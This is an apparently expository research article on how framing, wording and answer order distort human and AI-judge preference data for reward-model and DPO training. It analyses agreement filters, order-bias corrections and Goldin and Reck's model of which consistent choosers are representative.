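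It is less clear that wording caused these changes. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the decisions are debatable. One version of the app request says "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". People also change their scores even when the presentation stays the same, as the ratings of the reply to "Hello" show. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to compare how often large changes occur between two wordings and between two showings of the same wording. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a task with 10,000 ratings would add just $250 to a $5,000 budget. Their follow-up survey deliberately varied the wording, but it had only 15 participants.

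They also report that more consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than less consistent ones. "Consistent" has a different meaning here. For each annotator, they divided the variation in scores among different requests on one theme, such as privacy, by the variation among random sets of that person's ratings. An annotator who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones can therefore come out as inconsistent. The 13-point gap shows that the two groups judge harm differently, but not that either group is more sensitive to framing.

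Ghafouri and colleagues report in their main text that removing the less consistent half of the annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives counts from a simulation in which random panels of five annotators voted on each prompt. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. With panels this small, some labels could flip by chance. The paper leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, but filtering would change whose standards the model learns. Anyone who discards judgments has to account for this selection effect.

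### Order bias in AI judges

Researchers can test the effect of order on a much larger scale with AI judges. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) gave three language models 27,734 pairs of answers to questions with no objectively correct answer. The researchers randomized the order of each pair, so a judge that ignored order would pick the second answer about half the time. All three models picked it more often, by margins far too large to be chance.

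A simple calculation turns these rates into a minimum number of affected picks. Assume that a judge always makes the same pick when it sees the same pair in the same order. Let *s* be the share of pairs for which it picks whichever answer comes second, and *f* the share for which it picks whichever comes first. On the remaining pairs it sticks with one answer, which comes second half the time. The rate of second picks is therefore

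$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - f}{2}$$

Doubling the excess over 50% gives *s* − *f*. The share of pairs whose result depends on order is *s* + *f*, which is at least as large.

| Judge | Picks the second answer | Least share of pairs that depend on order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 52.1% | 4.2% |

The true shares could be much higher, because picks that favour the first answer cancel out picks that favour the second, just as the changes in the app ratings did. Developers could find all the order-sensitive judgments only by showing each pair in both orders, and could then remove them. These judges date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

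Wedgwood and colleagues note that the human judges preferred the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time. The researchers assigned the positions at random after the judges had made their picks, so this figure had to come out near 50% however strongly the original order had influenced them. It therefore doesn't show that people are immune to order.

### When the question changes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question alone could change what a system learns. Participants first learned a driving game in which players lose points for moving, gain a few for collecting coins and gain 50 for reaching the goal. Three groups of nine people then compared the same pairs of short routes, but each group answered a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

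Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the question did not change what counted as success. The "immediate outcomes" question still moved people's picks slightly, but statistically significantly, towards the routes that had earned more points so far. The "decision-making" question moved picks slightly towards routes that wasted fewer opportunities, but not significantly. The researchers then fitted a reward function to each group's picks and checked how well a car would drive if it maximised that reward. When the fitting method assumed that people were judging what the question asked about, both specific questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did.

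A second experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the car to a random place. Neither of the new questions significantly shifted people's choices in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to both the points earned and where the car ended up, but it significantly shifted choices towards the routes that showed better decisions. Developers can't assume that a reworded question will have the effect they want.

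These questions are not frames, however. A route can have earned more points so far and still be part of a worse plan. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket is a mistake. Someone who answers the two questions differently may be right both times, and a system designed to make the answers agree would discard good information. Developers should therefore decide which question they mean to ask before they test whether the answers stay the same across frames.

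Christian and colleagues varied the user's prompt but not the question put to judges. They had ten publicly available reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" They then replaced "best" with "worst". A good answer to one of these prompts should usually be a bad answer to the other, so this is not a change of frame. But many words scored badly on both prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

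With the "best" prompt, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. With the "worst" prompt, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models individually showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models may be less sensitive to differences among harmful answers because developers ask people which answer is better rather than which is worse. This remains a conjecture because they did not train models on both kinds of question. Replacing "best" with "greatest" tests framing more closely, since it hardly changes the meaning. The two sets of scores were highly correlated in all ten models.

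### Whether a better noise model would be enough

A statistician might object that existing tools can handle messy data without four categories of rating. Developers can give the Bradley-Terry model extra parameters for each annotator, item or frame, and estimate the size of the distortions from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but reply that the four kinds of rating need different treatment. They argue that a single noise distribution hides the difference between a rating that carries no information about someone's values and one that carries information only while the frame stays fixed. They add that the errors are not symmetric, since the less consistent annotators were also more permissive about harm.

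The point about asymmetry is weak against the richer models, which can include an adjustment for each annotator's leniency. Order bias also suits them well. For the earlier judge swayed by screen order, the log-odds of picking A are about 2.20 when A comes first (90% of picks) and −0.41 when it comes second (40%). If coming first adds a bonus *b* to the log-odds for whichever answer is there, then

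$$r_A - r_B + b = 2.20 \qquad r_A - r_B - b = -0.41$$

which gives a bonus of 1.30 and a reward gap of 0.90 in favour of A. The statistical model can rank the two answers, as P* cannot, because it assumes that the bonus is the same for both. Data from many pairs could show whether that assumption is reasonable.

Wording is more difficult because two descriptions have no natural midpoint. A model could estimate how much more often people choose surgery after reading survival figures than after reading mortality figures. To assign surgery a single reward, the developers would still have to decide which description shows what patients value, or how much weight each deserves. Ghafouri and colleagues' distinction between missing information and information that depends on the frame is most useful here, because more ratings can reduce random error but can't show which of two stable, conflicting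 answers to trust.

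## Training only on comparisons that agree across framings

Developers can keep only the judge's picks that stay the same when the frame changes, instead of modeling how the frame biases the judge. This procedure, called an agreement filter, has four steps.

1. Choose the frames. Two orders and three wordings of the question, for example, give six frames.
2. Have the judge compare each pair of answers once under every frame.
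3. Keep a pair only if the same answer wins every time. The surviving pairs are the agreed comparisons.
4. Train on the agreed comparisons in the usual way, with a reward model or with DPO.

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) follows these steps on a small scale to make a language model's writing sound more like speech. The model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, and the researchers formed 382 pairs of answers of similar length. An AI judge compared each pair in both orders and picked the same answer both times for 307 pairs. The researchers used 240 of these for DPO and held out the rest. After a first round of training on 89 pairs, the model won 18 comparisons on held-out prompts, lost 2 and tied 4. So the filter can leave enough data to train on, but researchers would also have to train a model on all 382 pairs to find out whether filtering helps.

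### What the filter does to the reward gap

Let *t* be the judge's log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B when order has no effect. If coming first adds *b*, the log-odds are *t* + *b* when A comes first and *t* − *b* when it comes second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for AI judges. It does not derive the effect of a filter, but that follows from the model in one line.

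Write σ(*x*) for the Bradley-Terry probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so that σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) = e^*x*. If the two picks are independent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{A wins twice})}{P(\text{B wins twice})} = \frac{\sigma(t+b)\,\sigma(t-b)}{\sigma(-t-b)\,\sigma(-t+b)} = e^{t+b}\,e^{t-b} = e^{2t}$$

The log-odds among agreed comparisons are therefore exactly 2*t*. The order bias cancels, and the gap doubles because each agreed comparison contains two picks. The table compares the filter with pooling, which trains on every pick from both orders, for a close pair and an easy pair, both with an order bias of 1.

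| | True gap 0.5 | True gap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A when it comes first | 82% | 98% |
| Judge picks A when it comes second | 38% | 88% |
| The two picks agree | 42% | 87% |
| A's share of agreed comparisons | 73% | 99.8% |
| Gap learned from agreed comparisons | 1 | 6 |
| A's share of all picks, pooled | 59.8% | 93.1% |
| Gap learned from pooling | 0.40 | 2.61 |

Pooling understates both gaps by different proportions, so no single factor can correct it. The filter doubles both gaps, so developers can halve the rewards after training. The same doubling occurs with the earlier judge, who picked A 90% of the time in first place and 40% in second. A wins in both positions in 36% of trials and B in 6%, so the log-odds after filtering are 1.79. Half of that is 0.90, which matches the gap from the model with an order term.

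Halving the rewards doesn't change which answer scores higher, but it affects the next stage of training, where developers weigh reward against drift from the starting model. If they leave the rewards doubled, the language model will drift further than they intended. They could instead double the penalty for drift, or the setting in DPO that plays the same role.

### When halving is the wrong correction

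The derivation assumes that the two picks are independent. This fails if a person remembers their earlier pick, or if each judge has a fixed leaning. Suppose each judge always makes the same pick when shown the same pair in the same order, but judges differ, with 82% picking A when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. If coming first never hurts an answer's chances, everyone who picks A in second place also picks it in first place. So 38% of the judges agree on A, 18% agree on B, and 44% switch. The log-odds among agreed comparisons are then 0.73, which is above the true gap of 0.5, but halving it gives 0.36, which is too low. If order had no effect on these judges, the filter would keep every pair and the log-odds would need no correction.

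Developers can check this assumption by showing some pairs twice in the same order. If judges pick A 82% of the time and their picks are independent, they will repeat their first pick in about 70% of cases. Judges with fixed leanings will always repeat it. An AI judge that runs without random sampling will nearly always repeat it too.

The biases also have to cancel. With *K* frames that add biases *b*₁ to *b_K*, the log-odds among agreed comparisons are

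$$Kt + b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_K$$

Dividing by *K* leaves the true gap plus the average bias. Swapping the order of two answers makes the biases equal and opposite, so they average to zero, but there is no reason to expect this of two wordings. In the lung cancer study, 82% of people chose surgery after reading survival figures and 56% after reading mortality figures. If one judge picked at these rates, the log-odds for surgery would be 1.52 and 0.24. After filtering and halving, surgery's lead would be 0.88, the midpoint of the two. Adding a second survival wording with the same effect as the first would raise the lead to 1.09.

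For a judge whose picks vary from one showing to the next, the corrected filter therefore averages the log-odds across frames, so the result depends on how many frames of each kind the developers chose. Bernheim and Rangel's objection to majority rule over frames applies here too. The filter can also disagree with P*. On the close pair in the table, the judge usually picks B when B comes first, so P* leaves the answers unranked. But the judge's picks in the two orders agree in 42% of trials, mostly on A, and a reward model trained on those trials will rank A above B.

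### What the filter lets through

A judge who guesses will pass a two-frame filter half the time. With *K* frames, each pick after the first has a one-in-two chance of matching it, so the guesser passes with probability 2^(1−*K*). This is 25% for three frames and 3% for six, and getting below 1% takes eight frames.

A two-frame filter can increase the share of guesses in the data. On the close pair, a careful judge who is swayed by order passes the filter 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a guesser. If 20% of the judges are guessing, they supply 23% of the comparisons that pass. Their picks split evenly between A and B, which pulls the learned gap towards zero.

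Order-swapping works much better against a judge that picks whatever comes first. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed judgments that other researchers had collected from AI judges. When shown the same two answers in both orders, one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, had picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments. An agreement filter would discard almost all of this model's judgments.

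Keeping only the comparisons that agree across framings does not remove a bias that is present in every frame. If a judge's preference for long answers adds *c* to the log-odds of the longer answer A, the two orders give log-odds of *t* + *c* + *b* and *t* + *c* − *b*, and the comparisons where both orders agree give 2(*t* + *c*). In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one more elaborate than the other, and it preferred the elaborate one every time.

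More comparisons of the same answers can't solve this problem. Xu and colleagues prove that raising the estimated quality of every long answer and lowering the estimated taste for length by the same amount leaves the predicted picks unchanged. A statistical correction for length therefore depends on an assumption, such as that long answers are no better on average. The correction helped on LLMBar, a test that includes attractive but worse answers, and hurt on two other datasets. It made a large difference for five cheap judges but none for the most capable ones, which did not have the length bias.

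Xu and colleagues suggest that developers either check the correction against a few labels they trust, or write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare both versions with other answers. The second option treats length as a frame, so the agreement filter can keep a comparison only if the same content wins at both lengths. This is reasonable only if the extra words are padding, because a longer answer is better when it adds an explanation the user needs.

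### Why close pairs matter

The filter keeps 87% of trials on the easy pair and 42% on the close one. If developers show each order twice and require all four picks to agree, it keeps 75% and 11%. As they add more frames, easy comparisons make up a larger share of the remaining data.

With enough data, this imbalance does not distort the fitted rewards if the Bradley-Terry model fits the agreed comparisons exactly. If it does not fit exactly, training finds the closest pick rates that have the Bradley-Terry form. Pukdee and colleagues measure closeness by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra training penalty from predicting with the fitted rates instead of the real ones. Common pairs count for more in this average, so a filter that removes close pairs moves the fit towards the easy pairs.

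Cai and colleagues point out that pooled data generally do not fit any single set of rewards. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the order bias is 2. Pooling both orders gives log-odds of 0.45 for each neighbouring pair and 1.05 for the top answer against the bottom one. No set of rewards can match all three numbers, because 0.45 + 0.45 is 0.90, not 1.05. If each pair appears equally often, training gives gaps of about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.99. Using only the comparisons where the same judge picks the same answer in both orders would give gaps of 2, 2 and 4, which are consistent with each other and twice the true gaps.

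More comparisons do not fix a poor fit. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial sets of preferences that had the same best-fitting rewards, but only one set followed the Bradley-Terry model. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted pick rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry set and 6.6 for the other.

They also identify two features of a dataset that make rewards easier to learn: large gaps between answers, and comparisons that link the answers well to each other. An agreement filter increases the average gap but can remove links. Suppose A and B each beat several weaker answers, C and D do the same with a different set, and the result of every comparison between the two groups depends on the order in which the answers are presented. After the filter removes those comparisons, the remaining data don't show whether A is better than C. A reward model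 will still score both, but the difference between their scores will come from how it generalises from other answers.

Pukdee and colleagues tested how much these features matter by training reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and measuring their accuracy on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. Training on SHP, which had the smallest gaps but the best links to the test questions, gave 78% accuracy. Two datasets with larger gaps and poorer links gave 74% and 75%. UltraFeedback's own training data, which had the largest gaps and fairly good links, gave 82%.

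When training a language model directly on comparisons, harder pairs may be more useful than the easiest ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (*AIR*, 2025) scored answers from 0 to 9 and found that DPO worked best on pairs of good answers whose scores differed by two or three points. This suggests a strict agreement filter could remove some of the most informative data, though they did not test such a filter.

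### Averaging the picks or modelling the bias

Pooling keeps the close pairs but weakens what a model learns from them. Liu and colleagues derive the size of the effect for answers of nearly equal quality. Showing both orders and averaging the results multiplies the learned gap by

$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(b/2)$$

where *D* is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. An order bias of 1 gives a factor of 0.79, which matches the fall from 0.5 to 0.40 in the table. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a factor of only 0.36.

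Each judge has its own factor, so pooling several judges gives less influence to those with a strong order bias, even if they are good at recognising quality. In real judgments from 15 AI judges, averaging both orders left the median judge with 93% of the sensitivity to quality that it had in a model with an order term. Llama-4-Scout kept 54%. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, a fit that ignored order ranked an early Claude model above GPT-4. Adding the order term put GPT-4 above the Claude model, in agreement with human votes.

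A model with an order term also needs fewer judgments, because developers don't have to show every pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues give the exact condition for separating order bias from quality, and a loop of three answers is enough to meet it. If the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, adding the three log-odds cancels the differences in quality and leaves three times the order bias. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends such models over average win rates, with further terms for length and for a judge's preference for particular models.

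On close pairs, the filter loses less information than its discard rate suggests. It discards 58% of the trials on the close pair in the table. But if the picks are independent, a comparison of Fisher information shows that developers need only about 16% more trials to estimate the gap as precisely as they could with an order term of known size. On the easy pair they would need about 14 times as many, because the size of a large gap shows mainly in how often the judge picks the worse answer, and the filter removes nearly all of those picks.

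Developers who save the discarded trials can also use them to estimate the order bias. By the same algebra as before, when the two picks conflict, the log-odds that both went to the answer shown first rather than the answer shown second are 2*b*, whatever the quality of the answers.

The judge can also be trained to be less sensitive to order. *J4R* (2025) trains AI judges with a reinforcement learning method that treats the two orders of a pair as versions of the same problem. Such training helps, but many conflicts remain. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) had small models rank lists of answers, then used the top and bottom answers as a training pair. On one benchmark, reshuffling the list changed this pair 76% of the time for an untrained ranker, 50% after training on averages over several orders, and 36% with the best method. Picking both ends of a list is harder than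 comparing two answers, so conflicts would be less frequent for ordinary pairs.

### Filters in use

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter to the individual criteria within a judgment. Its AI judge predicts which of two computer programs a person will prefer. The judge lists criteria, such as correctness or visual appeal, and decides which program is better on each. It then repeats these decisions with the programs in the opposite order, discards every criterion whose verdict changes, and uses the rest to make an overall choice.

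| | Verdicts for A | Verdicts for B | Ties | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 44.4% | 31.5% | 24.1% | +12.9 points |
| After the filter | 40.3% | 42.0% | 17.7% | −1.7 points |

Measured by which program won more criteria in each example, A's lead fell from 17.3 points to −0.9. People favoured A by 1.6 points.

Li and colleagues state that the filter removed 25,464 verdicts, or about 34%, but their totals fall from 75,177 to 55,511, a drop of 19,666, or 26%. If the totals are right, the percentages in the table imply that the filter removed about a third of the verdicts for A and less than 2% of those for B. Order bias would produce this kind of imbalance, because a judge that favors the first position but still picks the program in second place will usually pick it again when it moves to first.

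A filter that requires agreement in both orders will remove most of an order bias whether or not the remaining verdicts are right, so the improved balance is not evidence of better judgment. Accuracy is a better test, and adding the filter raised it from 63.6% to 64.6% on 3,785 examples. Li and colleagues used the filtered verdicts only to judge programs and did not train a model on them.

Filtering by criterion preserves a lot of data. At least one criterion failed the test in 92.9% of examples, so requiring every criterion to pass would have left only 7.1%. But consistent mistakes can still get through. In one example, the judge favoured a program for letting the user change its settings while it runs, although neither program allowed this. If the judge makes that mistake in both orders, swapping the order won't remove it.

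*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes a similar-sounding filter, but it is meant to identify attentive users rather than comparisons that agree across framings. Each user compares answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Someone who picks at random will choose the stronger model's answer half the time, while an attentive user will choose it more often. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these picks, and the developers drop the users with the lowest estimates.

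This filter can catch people who click without reading, but it doesn't check whether an attentive user would change their mind under another wording. It can also drop attentive people with unusual tastes, because someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers half the time looks the same as someone who is guessing. In tests with 400 simulated users, keeping the most attentive 80% raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. Cai and Li simulated the attentive users with a reward model and added random picks, so the tests don't show how well the filter works on people.

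In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked each comparison against a separate reward model and kept it only if the reward model also scored the chosen answer higher. In four of the five public datasets they studied, 70–80% of comparisons passed. They combined this check with filters for the quality and type of request to build a dataset that was 30% smaller than the best of the five and trained better models. No single filter, including the reward check, was enough on its own.

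Agreement between two judges is different from one judge giving the same answer under two framings. A person and a reward model can agree because both favor length or both respond to the same wording. They can also disagree because the person noticed something the reward model missed, and then the filter removes a good comparison.

### What experiments have compared

Some experiments come close to testing the agreement filter against alternatives. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares hard labels, which mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, with soft labels, which record how often attempts to continue from that step succeed. The two performed about equally well on the full data. A consensus filter improved both, and hard labels then did much better than soft ones. This result may not carry over to preferences. A step in a proof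 is either correct or not, so a value in between is mostly noise, but when people compare two answers to an open question, a 60% preference may accurately describe what they think.

Developers could also avoid order effects by having the judge score one answer at a time. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on such scores averaged 43.5 points across several benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for models trained on pairwise scores averaged over both orders. When Li and colleagues predicted people's preferences between programs, however, comparing the programs directly on each criterion gave 61.8% accuracy, while scoring them separately gave 55.0%. The two studies measured different outcomes, and neither filtered whole comparisons for agreement.

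None of these experiments compares a model trained only on human comparisons that agree across frames with one trained on all the human comparisons, so they don't show whether the filter would improve a model that learns from people. A fair test would give each method the same number of judgments, because the filter uses at least two on every pair, while a model with an order term could use them to cover twice as many pairs. The test set should also include pairs on which people's picks conflict. Filtering those pairs out would remove most of the close pairs and make the filter look better than it is.

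## What consistent judgments reveal about everyone else

If the order of the answers sways some judges more than others, an agreement filter removes more of those judges' picks, and the remaining data mostly show what the steadier judges want. This selection does no damage if both groups want the same things, but they may not. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, for example, the more consistent annotators were also the stricter ones.

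Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, work out how much an analyst can learn about each group. Their running example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. The company needs a customer's permission under an opt-in policy, but under an opt-out policy it can use the data unless the customer objects. Suppose 40% of customers share their data under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. Choices under opt-in suggest that most customers would rather not share, while choices under opt-out suggest that most would rather share.

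### Four assumptions

For each customer *i*, let the frame *D* be 0 under opt-in and 1 under opt-out. *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) record what the customer would do under each policy, with 1 for sharing and 0 for not sharing. The analyst sees only one of the two, because each customer faces only one policy. *Y*\* is the option the customer really prefers, and the model takes for granted that everyone has such a preference. *C* is 1 for a consistent chooser, whose *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are the same, and 0 for anyone else. The 2018 working paper then makes four assumptions:

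| Assumption | In symbols | In the privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | $Y_i^*$ does not depend on $D_i$ | Changing the default doesn't change which option a customer prefers |
| Random assignment to frames | $(Y_i(0), Y_i(1)) \perp D_i$ | The policy a customer faces is unrelated to how they would choose |
| Consistency principle | $C_i = 1 \Rightarrow Y_i = Y_i^*$ | A customer who would make the same choice under both policies prefers what they choose |
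| Frame monotonicity | $Y_i(1) \ge Y_i(0)$ for all $i$ | Nobody shares under opt-in who would refuse under opt-out |

Frame separability is the assumption that the default really is a frame. The company can guarantee random assignment by drawing lots. The consistency principle is a weaker version of revealed preference, because Goldin and Reck infer preferences only from the choices of consistent choosers. Monotonicity rules out contrarians, such as a customer who distrusts companies and always rejects the default.

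### What 40% and 65% reveal

A customer who shares under opt-in has gone against the default. By monotonicity, they would also share under opt-out, so they are consistent, and by the consistency principle they prefer sharing. These customers make up 40% of the total. By the same reasoning, the 35% who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in, and they prefer not to share. The two figures come from different groups of customers, but random assignment makes each group representative, so the analyst can add them. This means 75% of customers are consistent, and the other 25% follow the default.

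Writing *Ȳ*(0) and *Ȳ*(1) for the shares who choose option 1 under each frame, the share of consistent choosers who prefer it is

$$E[Y^* \mid C=1] = \frac{\bar Y(0)}{\bar Y(0) + 1 - \bar Y(1)} = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} \approx 0.53$$

So 53% of the consistent customers prefer sharing. The analyst gets this figure without being able to identify every consistent customer. For instance, someone who shares under opt-out may want to share or may just be following the default.

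We can't tell from the choices what the 25% who follow the default prefer. The proportion of all customers who want to share therefore lies between the two observed rates, 40% if none of the 25% want to and 65% if all of them do.

The range depends heavily on monotonicity. Suppose a share *α* of customers are contrarians, who go against whichever default they get. They add *α* to both the 40% and the 35%, so only 40% − *α* of customers consistently prefer sharing and 35% − *α* consistently prefer not sharing. *α* can be at most 35%, and at that extreme only 5% of customers are consistent. They all prefer sharing, and the other 95% could prefer anything. Without monotonicity, the data show only that between 5% and 100% of customers prefer sharing.

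The estimate for consistent choosers is less sensitive to contrarians. Subtracting the same number from 40 and 35 can only increase the larger one's share of the total, so at least 53% of consistent customers prefer sharing, however many contrarians there are. But even a majority under both frames wouldn't show what the population prefers. If 55% shared under opt-in and 60% under opt-out, as few as 15% might prefer sharing. An analyst can check subgroups for evidence of contrarians, since a subgroup that shares less often under opt-out would disprove monotonicity.

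### Why consistent people may be unrepresentative

The gap between the consistent choosers and the whole population depends on the covariance between preference and consistency:

$$E[Y^*] = E[Y^* \mid C=1] - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(Y^*, C)}{E[C]}$$

This follows from the definition of covariance, *E*[*Y*\**C*] − *E*[*Y*\*]*E*[*C*]. The first term is the share of people who are consistent and prefer option 1, which equals *E*[*C*] times *E*[*Y*\* | *C* = 1]. Dividing by *E*[*C*] and rearranging gives the formula. The covariance is positive if people who prefer sharing are more likely than others to be consistent, and zero if preference and consistency are unrelated.

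Suppose only 20% of the customers who follow the default would rather share. Then 40% + 0.2 × 25% = 45% of all customers prefer sharing. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.0625, and dividing by 0.75 gives the gap of about 8 points between 53% and 45%. A company that studied only its consistent customers would find that most of them prefer sharing, although most of its customers overall would rather not share.

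One reason for such a gap is that the same traits can affect consistency and preference. *Which Way To Nudge?* (Goldin, 2015) suggests experience, education and income as examples. A customer who has often changed privacy settings may find a default easy to override and may also have stronger views about tracking. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities* (2021) reports that nudges had more effect on people with lower socioeconomic status, financial literacy and numeracy. If the same holds for judges, discarding the inconsistent ones would give these groups less influence on what the model learns.

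The other reason is that people take more care over choices that matter to them. If opponents of tracking hate it, while those who like targeted advertising barely care, the opponents will opt out whatever the default is, and many of the others will accept the default. The consistent group will make sharing look less popular than it is. Similarly, a judge who finds one answer offensive will reject it in either position, while a judge who slightly prefers it may pick whichever answer comes first. An agreement filter therefore over-represents judges with strong opinions, much as it does easy comparisons.

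Whether a person is consistent also depends on how the framing changes. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* describes an experiment on Dutch pension contributions in which two defaults had similar overall effects but influenced different people. A default of suspending contributions for three years had the most effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements. A default of doubling contributions affected patient people and, especially, impulsive ones. By the same logic, judges who are consistent when the order of options changes may not be when the wording does.

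*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) used an earlier experiment on COVID-19 vaccination to compare the consistent choosers with a whole population. In the experiment, 34.2% of participants chose to stay unvaccinated when the default was no appointment, 30.3% when the default was an existing appointment, and 33.5% when there was no default. The formula implies that 31.5% of the consistent choosers preferred to stay unvaccinated. If people chose what they really wanted when there was no default, about 82% of those who followed the default preferred to stay unvaccinated.

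The 82% is a very rough estimate. The experiment had about 600 participants in three groups, and changing the default moved fewer than 4% of them. When Benkert and colleagues resampled the two default groups 5,000 times, the no-default figure fell outside the range between the two groups' figures in 45% of the samples. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that consistent choosers can be a good guide to the population when few people follow the frame, since here they were only two points off.

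### Giving each judge one order

Goldin and Reck's model applies directly to training data, though they don't discuss it. Option 1 is picking answer A, and the frame is 1 if A comes first. The developers show each judge the pair once, in a random order. If 65% of judges pick A when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, then 75% of judges are consistent, and 53% of those prefer A.

If each judge always gave the same answer to the same framing, an agreement filter would find the same 53%, but it would require asking every judge twice. Asking once also avoids the risk that a judge remembers the first showing. Goldin cites evidence that people may respond differently to a frame after seeing the same choice in another.

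The alternative is to wait before asking again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeats like these show which judgments changed, unlike the one-order design. But every repeat reversed the order, so the results don't show how many ratings would have changed if the order had stayed the same.

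The one-order design needs a lot of judges. With 100 judges per order, the standard error of the 53% is about 4.6 percentage points, based on the formula in Goldin and Reck's online appendix. To show with 95% confidence that the figure differs from an even split, developers would need about 720 judges per order, all looking at the same pair. That is impractical for most training data. Developers could instead combine many pairs to study a type of answer. For example, they could define option 1 as the longer answer and compare how often judges pick it when it comes first and when it comes second. This would show whether judges who pick consistently favour longer answers, but not which answer is better in any one pair.

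Guessing causes another problem because the model assumes that each judge has a fixed pick for each order. A guesser goes against the order half the time, so the formula counts guessers as consistent and splits them evenly between A and B. Suppose 20% of the judges are guessing. They account for 10 points of the 40% and 10 points of the 35%, which leaves 30% of all judges who consistently prefer A and 25% who consistently prefer B. So only 55% of judges are consistent, rather than 75%, but the share of consistent judges who prefer A hardly changes, from 53% to 55%.

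### Three ways to learn about the rest

Developers can adjust for traits they observe. They estimate what the consistent people in each group prefer, assume that the inconsistent people in the same group have the same preferences on average, and weight the groups by their size. Suppose half of the internet company's customers are experienced users and half are new:

| | Experienced | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|
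| Share data under opt-in | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Share data under opt-out | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Consistent | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Consistent customers who prefer sharing | 33% | 83% | 53% |

New users are more likely to follow the default, so the consistent group contains too few of them. Giving both groups equal weight raises the estimate for the whole population from 53% to 58%.

To do the same, a labelling project would have to record relevant traits, such as knowledge of the topic, and recruit enough judges of each kind to estimate both rates. It would also have to assume that consistency is unrelated to preference within each group. That assumption is doubtful if judges are consistent because they feel strongly about a particular answer, since their age or education won't capture that. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables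 explained little or none of the inconsistency in their harm ratings, though their measure did not capture sensitivity to framing. If recorded traits don't predict who is consistent, adjusting for them will barely change the estimate, whether or not it is biased.

Another remedy is to change how much attention people pay without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call something that does this a decision quality instrument. In their extension of the privacy example, some customers choose under conditions that make them less likely to follow the default. Simpler privacy controls might have this effect:

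| | Ordinary controls | Simpler controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share data under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Share data under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent customers who prefer sharing | 53% | 47% |

The simpler controls make another 20% of customers consistent, but only a quarter of these prefer sharing. The share of all customers who are consistent and prefer sharing therefore rises from 40% to 45%. The possible range for the share of all customers who prefer sharing narrows from 40–65% to 45–50%. The earlier majority for sharing among consistent customers was therefore a result of selection.

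If each further group of customers to become consistent were less keen on sharing than the last, and the decline followed a straight line, the population figure would be about 46%. This estimate uses the method in Goldin and Reck's online appendix, after correcting what seems to be a misprint in the last formula. The printed formula adds the trend's coefficients without the fractions that the derivation requires, and it would give 16%, which is outside the possible range.

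A labelling project could randomly give some judges more time, or warn them about order effects. The treatment must not make anyone less consistent, and the consistency principle has to hold both with and without it. Time pressure may violate that principle. A hurried judge could overlook a factual error in answer A and pick A in both orders, then pick B in both orders when given more time. Under the model, both picks would count as the judge's real preference. Goldin and Reck suggest checking for this by applying the treatment where there is no framing effect and seeing whether choices change. For judges, that means using pairs on which order makes no difference. A safer treatment might alter the order effect itself, for example by showing the answers side by side instead of one after the other.

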